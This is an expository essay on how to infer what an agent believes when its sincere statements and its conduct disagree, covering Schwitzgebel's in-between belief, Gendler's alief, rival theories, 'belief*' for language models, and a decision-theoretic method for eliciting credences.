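# Inferring what an agent really believes when its words and actions disagree

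## When people's words and actions disagree

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use "believing" something to mean regarding it as true. Most beliefs are mundane, and they interest other people mainly because, together with desires, they explain what a person does. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. Usually we can learn what Sydney believes equally well by asking her or by watching her. But sometimes a person states something with full conviction and then repeatedly acts as if they believed the opposite. Language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text and then usually to answer questions and carry out tasks, raise a similar difficulty when their answers do not match their decisions. In both cases, the problem is to work out which attitude produces the behaviour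 and whether that attitude counts as a belief.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes three invented people who pose the problem sharply.

Juliet is a white American philosophy professor. She has read the research on race and intelligence critically, finds the case for equality compelling, and defends it vehemently. Yet on the first day of each term, the black students in her class never look bright to her. An excellent essay surprises her more when it comes from a black student than from a white or Asian one, although her black students write excellent essays just as often. The bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to believe that a black applicant is clever, and she expects less wit from a black cashier. She may know this about herself and try to correct it, for instance by reading black students' comments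 with special generosity, which sometimes turns into condescension.

Kaipeng has studied the ancient Stoics, who taught that death is not an evil. He can recite their arguments, and they convince him each time. Yet he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. When a good person dies, he is sorry, and not only for those left behind. He also tries to put off his own death in ways that duty alone would not explain.

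Ben gets an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will close for a month, and he realises at once that he will have to drive another way. Yet on each of the next two mornings he takes the old road towards the bridge. He is thirty, so old age doesn't explain the mistake. He also forgets to leave extra time for the commute, and he persuades his spouse to fetch the dry cleaning without noticing that his new route runs past the shop.

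Schwitzgebel invented these people, so they are not evidence of how common such splits are. But inventing them lets him stipulate that Juliet is sincere, that her black students do as well as the rest, and that she is not fooling herself. Much of the difficulty in investigating real people is having to establish each of those things separately.

### Avowals, judgments and dispositions

When Juliet tells a colleague that the races are equally intelligent, she makes an avowal, a sincere statement of what she takes to be true. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that nobody can sincerely assert something without believing it. On that view, Juliet's sincerity would settle what she believes, however she grades. Schwitzgebel uses the ordinary, unanalysed notion of sincerity and leaves its connection to belief open.

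A judgment is the conscious act of concluding, at a particular moment, that something is true. Ben makes one as he reads the email, and a second later he is reading the next message. A disposition is a lasting tendency to act, feel or reason in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Corina, who runs a six-minute mile. This is true of her even while she is asleep, provided there are conditions in which she would run one. Opinions can persist in the same way. In another of the entry's examples, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, and he still holds that opinion during long stretches when he isn't thinking about ties.

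According to Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, a great many dispositions go with a single belief. His example, which Schwitzgebel quotes, is a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells himself and others so without hesitation, agrees when they say it, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from it. He is also prone to skate warily, shudder, picture accidents and warn the other skaters. A belief's dispositional profile is the whole set of tendencies typical of someone who holds it, in action, feeling and inference as well as speech. Juliet defends racial equality in debate and reacts with shock to openly racist remarks, but she lacks much of the rest of the profile for that belief. Schwitzgebel calls a partial match like this "in-between belief".

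Some gaps in a profile don't count against the belief. Ryle's skater might fail to warn the others because the sun is in his eyes, or because he would enjoy watching them fall through, but no one would conclude from either that he thinks the ice is thick. Schwitzgebel calls these excusing conditions. He insists that they must have limits, because an observer free to excuse every exception could credit anybody with any belief. He can say only roughly where the limits lie. An excuse goes too far when accepting it would make the description useless. For example, it would not help Juliet's students much to hear that she regards black people as equally clever except when she is grading, hiring or making conversation.

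Confidence also comes in degrees, and a credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. It is commonly defined in terms of betting. Suppose a bet pays $1 if a restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. Someone who thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to 75 cents for the bet, so her credence is 0.75. This idea is useful but fits the three cases awkwardly. Ben at his inbox might well pay 99 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the bridge is closed. If he is offered the same bet at the wheel the next morning, the offer will remind him of the email, so the price he would pay will not measure whatever was guiding him a moment earlier. Juliet's case is awkward for a different reason. She shows no half-heartedness in argument, so there is none for a middling credence to represent. Schwitzgebel argues that a person can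 fall short of a profile along several dimensions at once, which a single number often cannot describe.

### Where a mismatch can come from

People's words and actions can disagree even when their beliefs don't conflict. The clearest case is lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and wants to keep that opinion private. If he praises the purges in public, his praise is not a sincere statement of belief, and his silent disapproval is consistent with what he believes. Expressive talk need not involve conflicting beliefs either. Hannon's *Disagreement or Badmouthing?* argues that partisans often answer factual survey questions to cheer for their own side, and a respondent who does this while knowing the facts has only one view of them.

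Sometimes the observer creates the mismatch by getting the person's goal wrong. For example, a woman who says it will rain but leaves her umbrella at home looks inconsistent until the observer learns that she likes getting wet. Ryle points out that such errors need not be careless. Two different knots may begin with the same ten motions, so an onlooker who guesses the wrong knot may have reasoned well but guessed too early. He describes feinting as the art of exploiting this ambiguity.

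Weakness of will is harder to classify. A smoker may be certain that the next cigarette will harm her and light it anyway, simply because she wants it. Schwitzgebel gives a less clear example from his own life. He says that he values family over work, but he leaves for the office early, comes home late, and takes more delight in his rising prestige than in his son's successes at school. The late evenings could be weakness of will, but the delight is not something he chooses against his better judgment, and it looks more like a sign of what he finds important. He suspects that some cases of weakness of will do bear on what the person believes, especially when the lapses occur in many different conditions and include inferences that assume what the person denies.

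Breadth matters for habits and other automatic reactions too. A man on a glass floor high in the air trembles, though he would say that the floor can hold him. The philosopher Tamar Gendler, whose example this is, attributes such reactions to "alief", an automatic, associative response pattern that can conflict with belief. Schwitzgebel agrees that the man believes the floor is solid, because the deviation is narrow and arguably excusable. The same verdict is less tempting for Kaipeng, because he not only trembles but also regrets other people's deaths. Ben likewise does more than take an old turning out of habit. He plans his morning and his errands as though the old route were still in use.

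The natural description of Ben is that he forgot. On the simplest version, he believes the bridge is closed when he reads the email, loses track of the fact, and remembers it when he sees the bridge, so he never holds two competing attitudes at once. But while Ben says he forgot the bridge was closed, his wife can reasonably complain that he knows it is. Schwitzgebel agrees with her that Ben knows, because he treats knowledge as a capacity, which Ben has throughout. He treats belief as a tendency, which Ben has only patchily. Most epistemologists would resist this, since they hold that knowing something requires believing it. Whether forgetting involves a conflict about belief therefore depends partly on whether a belief must guide what a person does or need only be available when the person is reminded.

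Self-deception is the strongest candidate for a conflict about belief, but it is easy to diagnose too quickly. In *Belief in Belief* (Read the Sequences), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a man who claims there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. When they offer to listen for its breathing, measure the carbon dioxide, and throw flour in the air to reveal its outline, he says that it is silent, doesn't breathe, and lets flour pass through it. Yudkowsky argues that the man knows in advance exactly which results he will have to explain away, so somewhere in his mind there must be an accurate picture of a garage without a dragon. The man may think it is good to believe in the dragon, an attitude the philosopher Daniel Dennett named "belief in belief", and may be protecting his image of himself as a believer.

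The argument is persuasive if nobody has tested the man's claim before, but weaker if he has already tried the flour and the microphone himself, found nothing, and concluded in good faith that his dragon is undetectable. He would then make the same excuses without any hidden second picture, though he would be reasoning badly. Juliet's case doesn't even require self-deception, because she can know exactly how she reacts and still react that way.

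### What the agent would do in other circumstances

A single act rarely identifies the belief behind it. Ben might drive toward the closed bridge because he thinks it is open, because he wants to photograph the repairs, or because he has an errand on the near bank. His behavior in other circumstances would help distinguish these explanations. If a passenger mentioned the closure, a Ben who had forgotten it would smack his forehead, while a Ben who wanted photographs would say the closure was why he came. Schwitzgebel adds a subtler possibility, in which Ben is so finely balanced that he would take the correct turning if the car in front did, but would otherwise drive straight on for the bridge.

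Evidence of this kind is counterfactual, because it concerns what an agent would do, feel or infer if things were different. It follows from treating belief as a matter of dispositions, or tendencies to respond to conditions that may not hold now. Nobody can observe those different circumstances directly. One surprised look from Juliet over a black student's essay proves little, since that student may have written badly all term. Her surprise has to be compared with how surprised she would have been if a white student with the same record had handed in the same essay. An investigator can approximate the comparison by following Juliet through many essays, or by giving identical essays to many graders under different names, but both methods require assuming that nothing else relevant differs between the occasions or the graders. For some beliefs there is almost nothing to compare. The Stanford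 Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an American homebody who believes that there is at least one church in Nice, and it is hard to think of an ordinary situation in which that belief would show unless someone asked him.

When a person's conduct can be compared with her words, one test is surprise, because an event that contradicts what she expected tends to startle her whatever she said beforehand. A second test uses goals. An investigator who knows or can change an agent's goals can read its choices as evidence of what it believes. A third test uses cognitive load, a demand on attention or memory such as holding a long number in mind. This leaves less capacity for deliberate control, so it may weaken a response that depends on effort, like Juliet's generous reading of her black students' comments.

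## Philosophical accounts of what such a person believes

Juliet sincerely judges that the races are equally intelligent, yet she grades, hires and chats as though they were not. Philosophers have given five answers to the question of what she believes. She may believe what she judges, believe what her conduct suggests, shift between the two beliefs depending on the situation, or hold both at once. The fifth answer, which Schwitzgebel prefers, is that she may not quite hold either belief. Most defenders of these answers had other examples in mind, and Schwitzgebel applies them all to Juliet to compare them, so an answer that fails for her may still suit the case that inspired it.

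### She believes what she judges

The simplest answer is that Juliet believes what she says. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2007) starts with cases where this kind of answer is clearly right. Visitors to the Grand Canyon can walk onto a glass platform 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. They believe it will hold, or they would never step onto it, yet a reporter saw one woman clutching the side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues gave people a piece of fudge and then offered them two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a muffin and the other like dog faeces. People knew the ingredients were identical but were still reluctant to eat the second shape. Gendler herself once had to borrow cash from a friend in Baltimore because she had left her wallet in New Haven. While explaining this to the friend, she rummaged in her bag for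 the wallet to put the cash in.

She attributes these reactions to alief. An alief bundles a representation of something, a feeling about it and a readiness to act, linked by association. On the glass platform, the bundle consists of the sight of a drop, fear, and the tensing of muscles to step back. The surroundings can set off an alief whether or not the person notices. It then prompts behaviour directly, whereas a belief leads to action only in combination with a desire.

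More familiar explanations don't fit these cases. Rozin's participants were not trying to fool anyone, and they were not deceiving themselves, since they readily agreed that the fudge was fudge. Doubt can explain why someone leaves her umbrella at home and hopes for the best, but it doesn't explain why people throw darts less accurately at a photograph of someone they like, since they aren't relieved afterwards that the person is unhurt. Forgetting can't fully explain why Gendler reached for her missing wallet, because she was thinking about its absence at that moment.

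In all these cases, several signs of belief agree. The visitor says that the platform is safe, would bet on it, draws conclusions from it and, on the whole, acts on it, since she does walk out. Juliet's overall conduct does not match what she says she believes. Gendler's examples make it plausible that something other than belief can cause an isolated reaction, but the claim that it can cause years of biased grading and hiring goes further.

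Aaron Zimmerman reaches the same verdict as Gendler by considering how we treat people. In Schwitzgebel's summary, Zimmerman imagines a man who absent-mindedly carries his rubbish to the place where the bin used to stand. It would be wrong to belittle this man as ignorant or to argue him into accepting that the bin has moved, though both are normal ways to treat someone with a false belief. Schwitzgebel agrees but thinks that other ways we treat people count against the verdict. Ben can scold himself for stupidly thinking the bridge was still open. We can praise Juliet for reading the research well but hardly for her deep egalitarian convictions, and a good argument at the right moment might interrupt one of her racist reactions.

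Gendler's main reason for separating alief from belief, given in a later paper, is that they respond differently to evidence. Beliefs are meant to track the truth, so they should change as soon as the total evidence changes, whereas aliefs change only as habits do. Juliet formed her opinion about race by reading the research, but her reactions to students persist despite what the students write.

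Schwitzgebel gives counterexamples in which spontaneous responses change quickly and others in which avowals are slow to change. When he starts parking in a new lot, he begins to walk in a different direction as he leaves the office, sometimes immediately and without thinking about it. When someone tells him that "LOL" stands for "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love", his spontaneous responses to it change too. He also cites a 2009 study in which Ashby Plant and colleagues reported that implicit prejudice against black people fell dramatically with long exposure to Barack Obama's presidential campaign. They used the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair faces with positive and negative words. Juliet's avowed egalitarianism, by contrast, is tied to her politics, and he suspects that many liberals would be very slow to change their judgment if good evidence against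 it started to come in.

Some of these examples count against Gendler's account more than others. Her criterion is about what beliefs ought to do, so she can keep it and describe the stubborn liberal as believing irrationally. The Obama study fits her account about as well as his, since months of watching a successful black candidate could have built new associations without anyone weighing evidence. The new parking lot is harder for her to explain, because a single piece of information changes an automatic response straight away. It is also harder for Gendler to explain why people criticise Juliet's reactions as biased, since that criticism makes sense only if Juliet's reactions should have responded to the evidence about her students.

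### She believes what she acts on

David Hunter gives priority to conduct. According to Schwitzgebel, Hunter defines believing something as being disposed to act and react in ways that would serve one's goals if it were true. By this standard, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent. Her statements to the contrary show only that she is alienated from this belief, much as a smoker can crave a cigarette while rejecting the craving. This answer has practical appeal because Juliet spends far more time teaching than debating race, and a black student choosing classes has good reason to care more about how she grades than about what she says on race. Schwitzgebel admits that if he had to attribute only one of the two beliefs to her, he would choose the racist one.

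Schwitzgebel objects, though, that no one says, "I believe that black people are less intelligent, but that belief is false," as Hunter's view suggests they might. This proves little, because "It's raining, but I don't believe it is" sounds just as odd and can still be true. A stronger objection is that Hunter's own definition does not support his conclusion. Someone who rejects a claim as false will argue against it, at least sometimes reason from its denial, and may correct herself when she notices that she has relied on it. In those respects she is not disposed to treat the world as if the claim were true. Schwitzgebel concludes that being alienated from a belief is one way of only partly having it. Hunter allows that an in-between description may sometimes be appropriate.

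### Her belief changes with the situation

Perhaps Juliet believes in equality when she is debating it and loses confidence in it when she faces her class. Rowbottom first proposed this idea in 2007, and *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* develops it in terms of credences. He writes D(p | b) for a person's credence in a proposition p on the assumption that her background information is b. Everyone has many of these conditional credences, but only the one that matches a person's current information is active.

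A credence can then shift because new information activates a different conditional credence. Let p be "death is bad" and r be "death is imminent", and suppose that for Kaipeng, the Stoic who trembles on the battlefield,

D(p | r) = 0.9 and D(p | not r) = 0.1.

In his barracks, Kaipeng thinks death is remote, so his active credence that death is bad is 0.1, and he sincerely says that it isn't bad. On the battlefield he infers that death is imminent, his active credence rises to 0.9, and he trembles. The change may well be irrational, since the nearness of death is hardly evidence that death is bad, but Rowbottom is trying to explain Kaipeng's behaviour rather than justify it.

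A person's credence can also shift with their mood, even when their information stays the same. Antonio, another character of Schwitzgebel's, feels certain that God is involved in the birth of a child but finds the idea foolish when the church gossips have invaded his house. Rowbottom suggests that Antonio's credence in God is highest when he feels wonder, lower when he is calm, and lowest when he is irritated. People who ask what Antonio believes plausibly want to know his credence when he is calm.

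Schwitzgebel had made two objections to the earlier version of this view. First, if Juliet's belief depends on her situation, it is unclear what she believes while she mows the lawn, alone and not thinking about race. Second, she can have a racist reaction at the very moment she judges the races equal, for instance when she undervalues a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

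Rowbottom deals well with the case of Juliet mowing the lawn. Her credence need change only in response to particular triggers, such as meeting a black student, so it can stay the same while she mows, washes the dishes or sleeps. Belief ascriptions always assume some limits of this kind, since everyone accepts that reading a good book might change a person's beliefs. He deals less well with the case of Juliet grading an essay. He suggests that her credence may fluctuate too fast for her to notice, or that she may be wrong about it, thinking she is confident of something she doubts. Both are possible, but he concedes that fast shifting would be extremely hard to distinguish from a stable but peculiar set of tendencies. Asking Juliet for her credence as she grades would not help much, because she might be mistaken even if she answered confidently. Rowbottom claims only that shifting is a serious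 possibility for people like Juliet, and that it may be true of some of them and not others.

### She believes both, or neither quite

Brie Gertler seems to hold that people like Juliet have two contradictory beliefs. As Schwitzgebel reconstructs the reasoning, either a disposition to avow something sincerely or a general pattern of spontaneous reactions is enough for belief, so Juliet has both beliefs. Borgoni (2014), in *Dissonance and Irrationality*, also attributes two contradictory beliefs in relevant cases. She objects that the in-between account gives the wrong results when people ascribe beliefs to themselves and fails to capture the psychological conflict behind their behaviour. Both objections have some force in Juliet's case. When she says "I believe that the races are equal", it seems harsh to reply that this is not quite true. And when she tries to suppress a racist reaction,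 she seems to be struggling against something, which "halfway between believing and not believing" does not convey.

Schwitzgebel thinks that "she believes both" invites confusion until someone explains that Juliet acts and reacts as an egalitarian in some respects and not in others. After that explanation, he sees nothing useful in attributing both beliefs to her, just as it would not help to call an erratic computer both reliable and unreliable. He also argues that nobody can fully match the dispositional profiles of a belief and its denial at once, since the tendencies conflict. That argument works only if believing something means matching a dispositional profile, and he admits that it risks begging the question.

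Fred Sommers separates the two beliefs by distinguishing accepting a proposition as true from taking the world to be a certain way, which even an animal without language might do. A person can accept a proposition while taking the world to be otherwise, as an atheist who prays in a foxhole might. But this distinction doesn't fit Juliet neatly, because her egalitarian side includes a visceral reaction against blatant racism, and her bias includes judgments about individual students that she could put into words.

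Schwitzgebel argues that "believes" is a vague word, like "tall". A careful speaker who is asked whether a man of five foot eleven is tall will simply give his height. The right answer can also depend on why someone is asking. Schwitzgebel's computer is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job, so he might tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that it is stable, and tell a friend who needs to print her dissertation that it isn't. In the same way, we can say that Juliet believes in equality if we only want to know which side she will take in a debate, though a black student advising another about her class can fairly say that she doesn't. Neither answer works as a general description of her. He argues that every leading theory of belief should allow for such cases, because a state may fill only part of the role that the theory assigns to belief.

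Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, objects by comparing two visitors to the canyon walkway. One has no fear of heights, and the other, Fiona, is having a violent phobic reaction. Both sincerely judge that the walkway is safe, which lets us predict what they will assert, infer and bet. The obvious reason these predictions succeed for the first visitor is that he believes the walkway is safe, and Albahari thinks it inconsistent to reject that explanation for Fiona. Schwitzgebel could reply that we also expect someone who believes the walkway is safe to stand on it calmly, and Fiona doesn't. On this reply, the two visitors share a judgment, and the dispute is over whether that judgment is enough for belief when so little else accompanies it.

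### Tendencies or stored representations

Part of the disagreement about Juliet comes from a deeper one about what a belief is. Dispositionalists hold that believing something consists in having enough of the right tendencies. Representationalists hold that it consists in having a mental representation, perhaps something like a sentence or a map, that feeds into inferences, combines with desires, and causes those tendencies. For a representationalist, Juliet's speeches and grades are evidence of her beliefs roughly as a fever is evidence of an infection.

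Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, doubt that most beliefs have a typical set of tendencies. Someone who thinks that a cup contains hemlock will probably not drink from it, but Socrates did. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 in the morning may get up or stay in bed, depending on whether she has a train to catch. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena disposes most people to do very little, except perhaps to say so when they want to be informative. On this view, a belief has a content, and what that content leads to depends on everything else in the person's mind. They compare the dispositionalist to someone who tries to define the distance between two places by how long the journey takes with different modes of transport.

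Dispositionalists reply that every tendency in the profile holds only when other things are equal. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, illustrates this with the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. A person who believes this will normally refuse to wear them, but she might put them on to repel a suitor. He counts her readiness to do so as part of the belief, and he thinks ordinary people can recognise new tendencies of this kind as they come up. They surely can, but the list of such tendencies is endless, and a representationalist will say that people can extend it only because they already understand what the belief is about and can work out what it would lead to in each new situation.

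For a dispositionalist, a detailed description of Juliet's tendencies is a complete account of her belief. Representationalists also want to know what produces those tendencies, and they disagree about the answer. Some propose that a mind keeps its beliefs in separate stores. Juliet would then have an egalitarian belief in one store, which guides her speech and planning, and a racist belief in another, which guides her quick reactions. The philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. If those beliefs were in different stores, he could have relied on each at different times without noticing that they could not all be true.

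Moore and Botterill discuss a version of Juliet who says that all races are equally beautiful but responds more favourably to images of conventional white beauty. They credit her with only one belief, her conscious one, and attribute her responses to an informational state that operates below consciousness and differs in kind from belief. Blindsight is a precedent for such a state. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can identify shapes there and steer around objects.

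Moore and Botterill's proposal is plausible for responses that a skin conductivity test might detect. It is less plausible for Juliet on a hiring committee, because her bias shows in her conscious judgments. She consciously judges, for example, that a black applicant is not the most capable. A state that regularly leads to conscious judgments about particular people does much of what representationalists expect a belief to do, so Moore and Botterill would have to call it a belief or explain what it lacks.

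The two theories also disagree about whether Juliet has a real attitude beyond her tendencies. Schwitzgebel thinks that once someone knows all of her tendencies, there is no further fact about which attitude is the real one. If beliefs are stored representations, however, two women could have the same tendencies even though only one of them had stored a racist belief. That difference would be real even if no observation of their conduct could reveal it.

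Even so, knowing which representations Juliet has stored might not settle what she believes. Moore and Botterill give the example of an old friend named Konstantin. Forty years after university you can't recall his name, but you might still pick it out of a list, so the representation is still there but hard to access. They think that a representation can be available to many mental systems or just one, and can have effects every day or once in a lifetime. In their view, representationalism needs no rule for how widely available a representation must be, or how often it must have effects, before a person "really" believes something. On their theory, the question of which representations Juliet has and what each one does should therefore have a definite answer, but the question of what she believes may have a vague one. Because they allow this vagueness about belief, they are closer to Schwitzgebel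 than their dispute with him suggests.

### What belief ascriptions are for

If more than one description of Juliet fits the facts, we can choose between them by asking what we want to use the word "belief" for. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, identifies two uses: indicating what a person would say if asked, and predicting what she will do. Normally the same belief serves both uses, as when a teacher who believes class starts at two would say so if asked and will try to turn up at two.

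Daniel, a left-leaning graduate student, says with passion that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as lawyers and professors, but his spontaneous reactions don't always match. He corners a man clearing tables in a diner to tell him that his work is just as valuable as writing philosophy, and both of them notice how inauthentic it sounds. If he saw a labourer stretched out in an exit-row seat on a plane and an engineer cramped in a middle seat, he might briefly feel that something was wrong. When someone asks Daniel whether he believes in equal respect, he should probably just say yes, because a long account of these reactions would miss the point of the question. But two custodians gossiping about him can say, with some justice, that he doesn't think people like them deserve much respect.

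Schwitzgebel wants to reserve "belief" for the general pattern of how a person acts and reacts, and to use "judgment" for what she endorses on reflection. He argues that belief is one of the most important concepts in philosophy, so the word should name the most important thing it plausibly could, and that how people live matters more than what they endorse. He also thinks it is too comfortable to treat sincere endorsement as enough for belief, because Daniel could then discover what he believes about the working poor by consulting his own opinions, and he would be pleased with the answer. An account of belief that includes conduct requires him to examine how he treats people.

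Daniel might respond to this defensively, and a gentler critic who accepted that he holds the belief but pointed out his lapses might do more to change his behaviour. Schwitzgebel considers this an open empirical question with evidence on both sides. He also acknowledges that the argument rests on values and guesses about consequences that not everyone will share, which limits what it can establish about Juliet. Two people could agree about all of her tendencies and still use the word "believe" differently, because one needs to predict what she will say in a debate and the other her grades.

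### Deciding case by case

Albahari rejects the assumption that one of the five answers must fit every case. She holds that a person can count as believing something either by rationally endorsing it or by acting on it in the right way, which she defines by biological function. The function of belief is to track how things are and, together with desire, to guide action. Animals have beliefs in this sense. A frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken about what is food, and she thinks an alief could not be mistaken in that way, since it responds only to appearances. The function of alief is to speed up reactions by preparing the body and emotions. An alief can add a tremor to an action but does not direct it.

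This gives her a test. The investigator states the two sides of the conflict and checks which one the person endorses. The investigator then asks how the person, given their desires, would act and feel if they believed the other side, setting reflective behaviour aside. If the person does act and feel that way, they probably have the other belief too. If their conduct wavers but mostly follows what they endorse, the wavering is probably due to alief.

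A visitor who steps nervously onto the walkway and grins afterwards has an alief, because someone who really thought she was in danger would be terrified and try to get off. Fiona, the phobic visitor, feels and behaves exactly as she would if she thought the walkway were unsafe, so she believes both that it is safe and that it isn't. A man who flips a light switch although he knows the bulb has burned out has at most an in-between belief that it works, because he loses the tendency to flip the switch as soon as he pays attention. Much the same could be said of Ben. Albahari concludes that Juliet has contradictory beliefs, because she behaves exactly as a racist would. People who respond in racist ways only in psychological tests, such as being quicker to see an ambiguous image as a gun after seeing a black face, more likely have aliefs.

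"Exactly" is too strong for Juliet. Schwitzgebel describes her as reacting with shock to openly racist remarks, and shock is unreflective, so the test cannot set it aside. Her unreflective reactions are therefore mixed, which favours the in-between answer. Albahari's counterfactual question is still useful because it gives investigators a comparison they could try to make, between what the person does and what she would do if she believed the opposite and wanted the same things.

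### Machines and belief*

Schwitzgebel's general position, which he calls superficialism, is that whether someone believes something depends entirely on surface facts, meaning their actual and potential behaviour, their conscious experience, and the changes of mind that connect them. Brain states and low-level mental architecture matter only because they support the surface pattern. To defend this, he imagines that your friends Trina and Jordan both hate plaid dungarees and have all the same reactions to them, but that Jordan's inner architecture is unlike other people's. If we said that Trina believes the dungarees are hideous and Jordan only "schmelieves" it, he argues, we would still want a word for what the two have in common. He thinks that word would soon be more useful than either of the others, and that what it describes is what we should have meant by "belief" all along.

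An unfamiliar architecture therefore does not disqualify a machine. A lack of consciousness might. When we ask what a friend believes, we also want to know what she thinks and feels inwardly, including her doubts and her surprise, so Schwitzgebel holds that an entity with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between believer. He expects experts to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. In the meantime people will need to discuss what these systems are likely to do, and he proposes the term "belief*" for the behavioural side of belief, with no claim about consciousness. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if, roughly:

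- it consistently says so, or something equivalent, when someone asks directly;
- it frequently says so when the fact is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies it, professes ignorance of it, or denies what plainly follows from it;
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it, together with its other beliefs*, when they matter to what it is about to write;
- these tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence to the contrary.

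In March 2025 Schwitzgebel found that language models did not generally meet these conditions, though they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs and sometimes ranked eggs above waffles. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and then, later in the same reply, cobalt. Much more capable models have replaced both, so these results are little evidence about current systems. But they illustrate that belief* requires consistency rather than truth. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time, and reasoned from it, could meet the conditions.

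The conditions for a language model concern only the text it produces, but for a robot, physical actions count as well. Schwitzgebel describes a nurse's assistant robot that left some pills in a drawer, after which somebody secretly moved them. If the robot goes to the drawer at pill time, tells people the pills are there, and asks who moved them when it finds the drawer empty, it is natural to say it believed they were in the drawer. Language models that carry out tasks by writing commands are an intermediate case, since their decisions are also text. By the same reasoning, a model that affirmed something whenever asked but ignored it in its decisions would only partly have the belief*. Schwitzgebel expects that people will eventually drop the asterisk and that the meaning of "belief" will change to fit.

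The philosopher David Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" in a similar way. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had the belief, whether or not it is conscious or has beliefs in the full sense. Both terms let researchers describe a model without deciding whether it is conscious. Schwitzgebel's conditions start from the tendencies surrounding a single claim, whereas Chalmers's interpreter has to explain the system's behaviour more broadly, including what it seems to want.

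Goldstein and Levinstein also look inside the models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, and conclude that there is strong evidence that they represent the world internally. In one of their main examples, Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without describing the rules or the board. They then trained separate programs, called probes, to guess from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. A superficialist would care about this result only for what it suggests about the model's tendencies, but a representationalist would see it as evidence of the right kind of inner state. It isn't yet evidence of belief, and Levinstein has worked with Daniel Herrmann on criteria for when such a state would count as one.

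Nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein think the way models play strategic games suggests the kind of planning that involves beliefs and desires, but they do not find this evidence decisive. For them, the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that pursuing goals is the best explanation of them. This matters especially to interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. On their view, a system's beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to achieve what it wants, so we cannot infer a model's beliefs from its choices if it has no stable goals.

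## Inferring belief from choices when goals are uncertain

Most people have fairly stable goals, but an observer may not know what they are, and people with different goals can act alike while holding very different beliefs. Suppose Ingrid and Mats each come to a frozen lake and decide to walk round it. Ingrid is alone, and if she fell in she would probably die. Mats has friends nearby with a rope, so he would only get cold and wet. An observer who sees them both walk round the lake learns very little about how strong either thinks the ice is.

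### Crossing the ice

Decision theory makes this precise with utilities, which are numbers for how much an agent values an outcome. Give walking round the lake a utility of 0, crossing safely a utility of b, and falling through the ice a utility of −L. If p is someone's credence that the ice will break, the expected utility of crossing is

(1 − p)b − pL.

Someone who maximises expected utility crosses only if this is above zero, which means only if

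p < b/(b + L).

For Ingrid, b is 1 and L is 99, so she will cross only if p is below 0.01. She thinks the ice has a 2 per cent chance of breaking, so she stays off. For Mats, b and L are both 1, so he will cross only if p is below 0.5. He thinks the ice has a 60 per cent chance of breaking, so he stays off too.

Offering Ingrid and Mats a reward for crossing would mislead an observer about which of them is more confident that the ice will hold. A person crosses when b exceeds pL/(1 − p), which is about 2.02 for Ingrid and 1.5 for Mats. If the reward raised b to 1.75 for both, Mats would cross and Ingrid would not, even though he expects the ice to break and she is nearly sure it will hold.

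It works better to keep the two outcomes and change the source of the risk. Imagine a crane that either carries people to the far bank or drops them into the same freezing water, with a known chance q of dropping them. Ingrid and Mats must now choose between the crane and the ice. The ice is the better choice if

(1 − p)b − pL > (1 − q)b − qL,

which simplifies to (q − p)(b + L) > 0. Since b + L is positive for anyone who would rather arrive dry, the utilities drop out, and the person should take the ice whenever q is greater than p. If q is 0.3, Ingrid will choose the ice and Mats the crane. By varying q, the observer can find the point at which each of them is indifferent, and there q equals p. Seven choices, each halving the remaining range, are enough to pin p down to within one percentage point.

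The method doesn't depend on how much a person dislikes risk, because there are only two outcomes and anyone who prefers staying dry should want the higher chance of it. It even works for someone who secretly wants to fall in, since she would switch at the same value of q as anyone else with her credence, but in the opposite direction. Such comparisons are therefore attractive for studying any agent whose utility function is unknown, including language models.

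They do need other assumptions, namely that the person believes the stated value of q and doesn't prefer known odds for their own sake. Many people do prefer them, as the economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961. If Mats dislikes not knowing the odds, he might choose the crane even when q is 0.65, and the observer would then overestimate his credence that the ice will break.

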